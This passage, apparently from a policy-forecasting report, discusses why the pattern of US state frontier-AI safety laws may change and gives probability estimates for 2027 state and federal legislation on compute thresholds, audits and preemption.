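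### Reasons the pattern may break

The pattern comes mostly from bargaining before the autumn of 2026, and public alarm has grown since. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. His resignation was a main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bipartisan safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Alarm makes legislators more willing to introduce strict bills, but it may fade before the final negotiations.

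Developers' changed position on audits is a more specific reason for doubt. Business opposition is probably why earlier bills lost their audit requirements, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the requirement in Illinois. Even Anthropic's criticised draft requires outside evaluators. If the largest developers stop opposing audits, the remaining dispute will be over what auditors examine and who approves the auditors.

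The governors who sign or veto these bills are also changing. Newsom leaves office in January, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Georgia and Texas in November. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). However, opposing data centres does not necessarily mean supporting audits of AI models, and without an earlier veto to go by, it is harder to predict what a new governor will sign.

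Congress could also end the state pattern. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and plan many AI bills for January. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party cannot wait until 2028. According to Newsroom America, Hashim expects a frontier bill to pass in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. Technology writer Casey Newton is more cautious because Congress never passed meaningful regulation after a similar debate about social media following 2016.

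The seat counts support Newton's caution. In Hashim's early count, Democrats had perhaps 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and at most 261 in the House, where overriding a veto would take about 290. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. With the two parties sharing power, Cameron's model of veto bargaining fits better here than in most of the state cases. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, so overriding those laws is an obvious concession to offer him.

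### Predictions for 2027

In the table, a "frontier law" is a state statute that places safety duties on developers because of the models they train. An amendment that adds such duties to an existing law also counts. The deadline is 31 December 2027 unless the table gives another date. The percentages are rough judgments, because the state cases are too few and too closely related to give reliable frequencies. A prediction about new laws is void if no state passes one.

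| Prediction | Chance | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one state enacts a new frontier law | 80% | Three states already have one, and alarm has grown | No governor signs one |
| Every new frontier law uses 10^26 operations | 80% | All three states and the FRONTIER Act use it | A law with another figure or no compute test |
| Every new frontier law keeps its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | 65% | Three states share the figure, but the FRONTIER Act does not | A law with another size test |
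| A second state requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers | 50% | Illinois's example and developers' support | No such law |
| If so, the audits check compliance with the developer's own framework and start in 2028 or later | 70% | SB 315, New York's S 10373 and the 2025 text of SB 53 | Auditors must judge whether models are safe, or start in 2027 |
| No new frontier law lets private people sue over its catastrophic-risk rules | 90% | No current frontier law does | A law that does |
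| No state bans unreasonably risky releases or limits the pace of development | 85% | Such bans failed in California, New York and Illinois | A signed ban or limit |
| Sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act by 30 April, with containment duties | 60% | Bills often widen when they return | No new version, or one without them |
| Congress enacts a frontier statute | 30% | Democratic majorities, but divided government | A signed statute, which would count against a forecast this low |
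| If so, it overrides state disclosure and audit rules | 80% | Both federal texts do | A statute that leaves them in force |
| California changes SB 53's compute or revenue figure | 10% | The agency can only advise | An enacted change |

Few bills for the 2027 sessions are public yet. If the pattern holds, California's new bill to put "speed limits" on AI development will lose those limits or fail. A signed version that kept them would be the clearest evidence against the pattern. In New York, Senator Gounardes may reintroduce his audit bill, S 10373.

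The chance of a second audit mandate is about even because New York and California, both plausible candidates, have reasons to act and reasons to wait. Hochul has spoken of stricter safeguards, and Newsom asked his agencies for advice on mandatory verification before leaving office. But California has not opened its register of auditors, which opponents can cite as a reason to wait, and a California audit bill that stalls in 2027 could carry over and pass in 2028.

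Illinois's audit mandate has about a 70% chance of taking effect on 1 January 2028. This estimate assumes a 30% chance of a federal statute by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance that such a statute would override state rules, which together make a 24% chance of an override. It also assumes an 8% chance that Illinois postpones or repeals the mandate if Congress does not override it, so the full calculation is 0.76 × 0.92. Even an override would not necessarily end the audits, because the FRONTIER Act would replace Illinois's requirement with a nearly identical federal one, due within a year of enactment.
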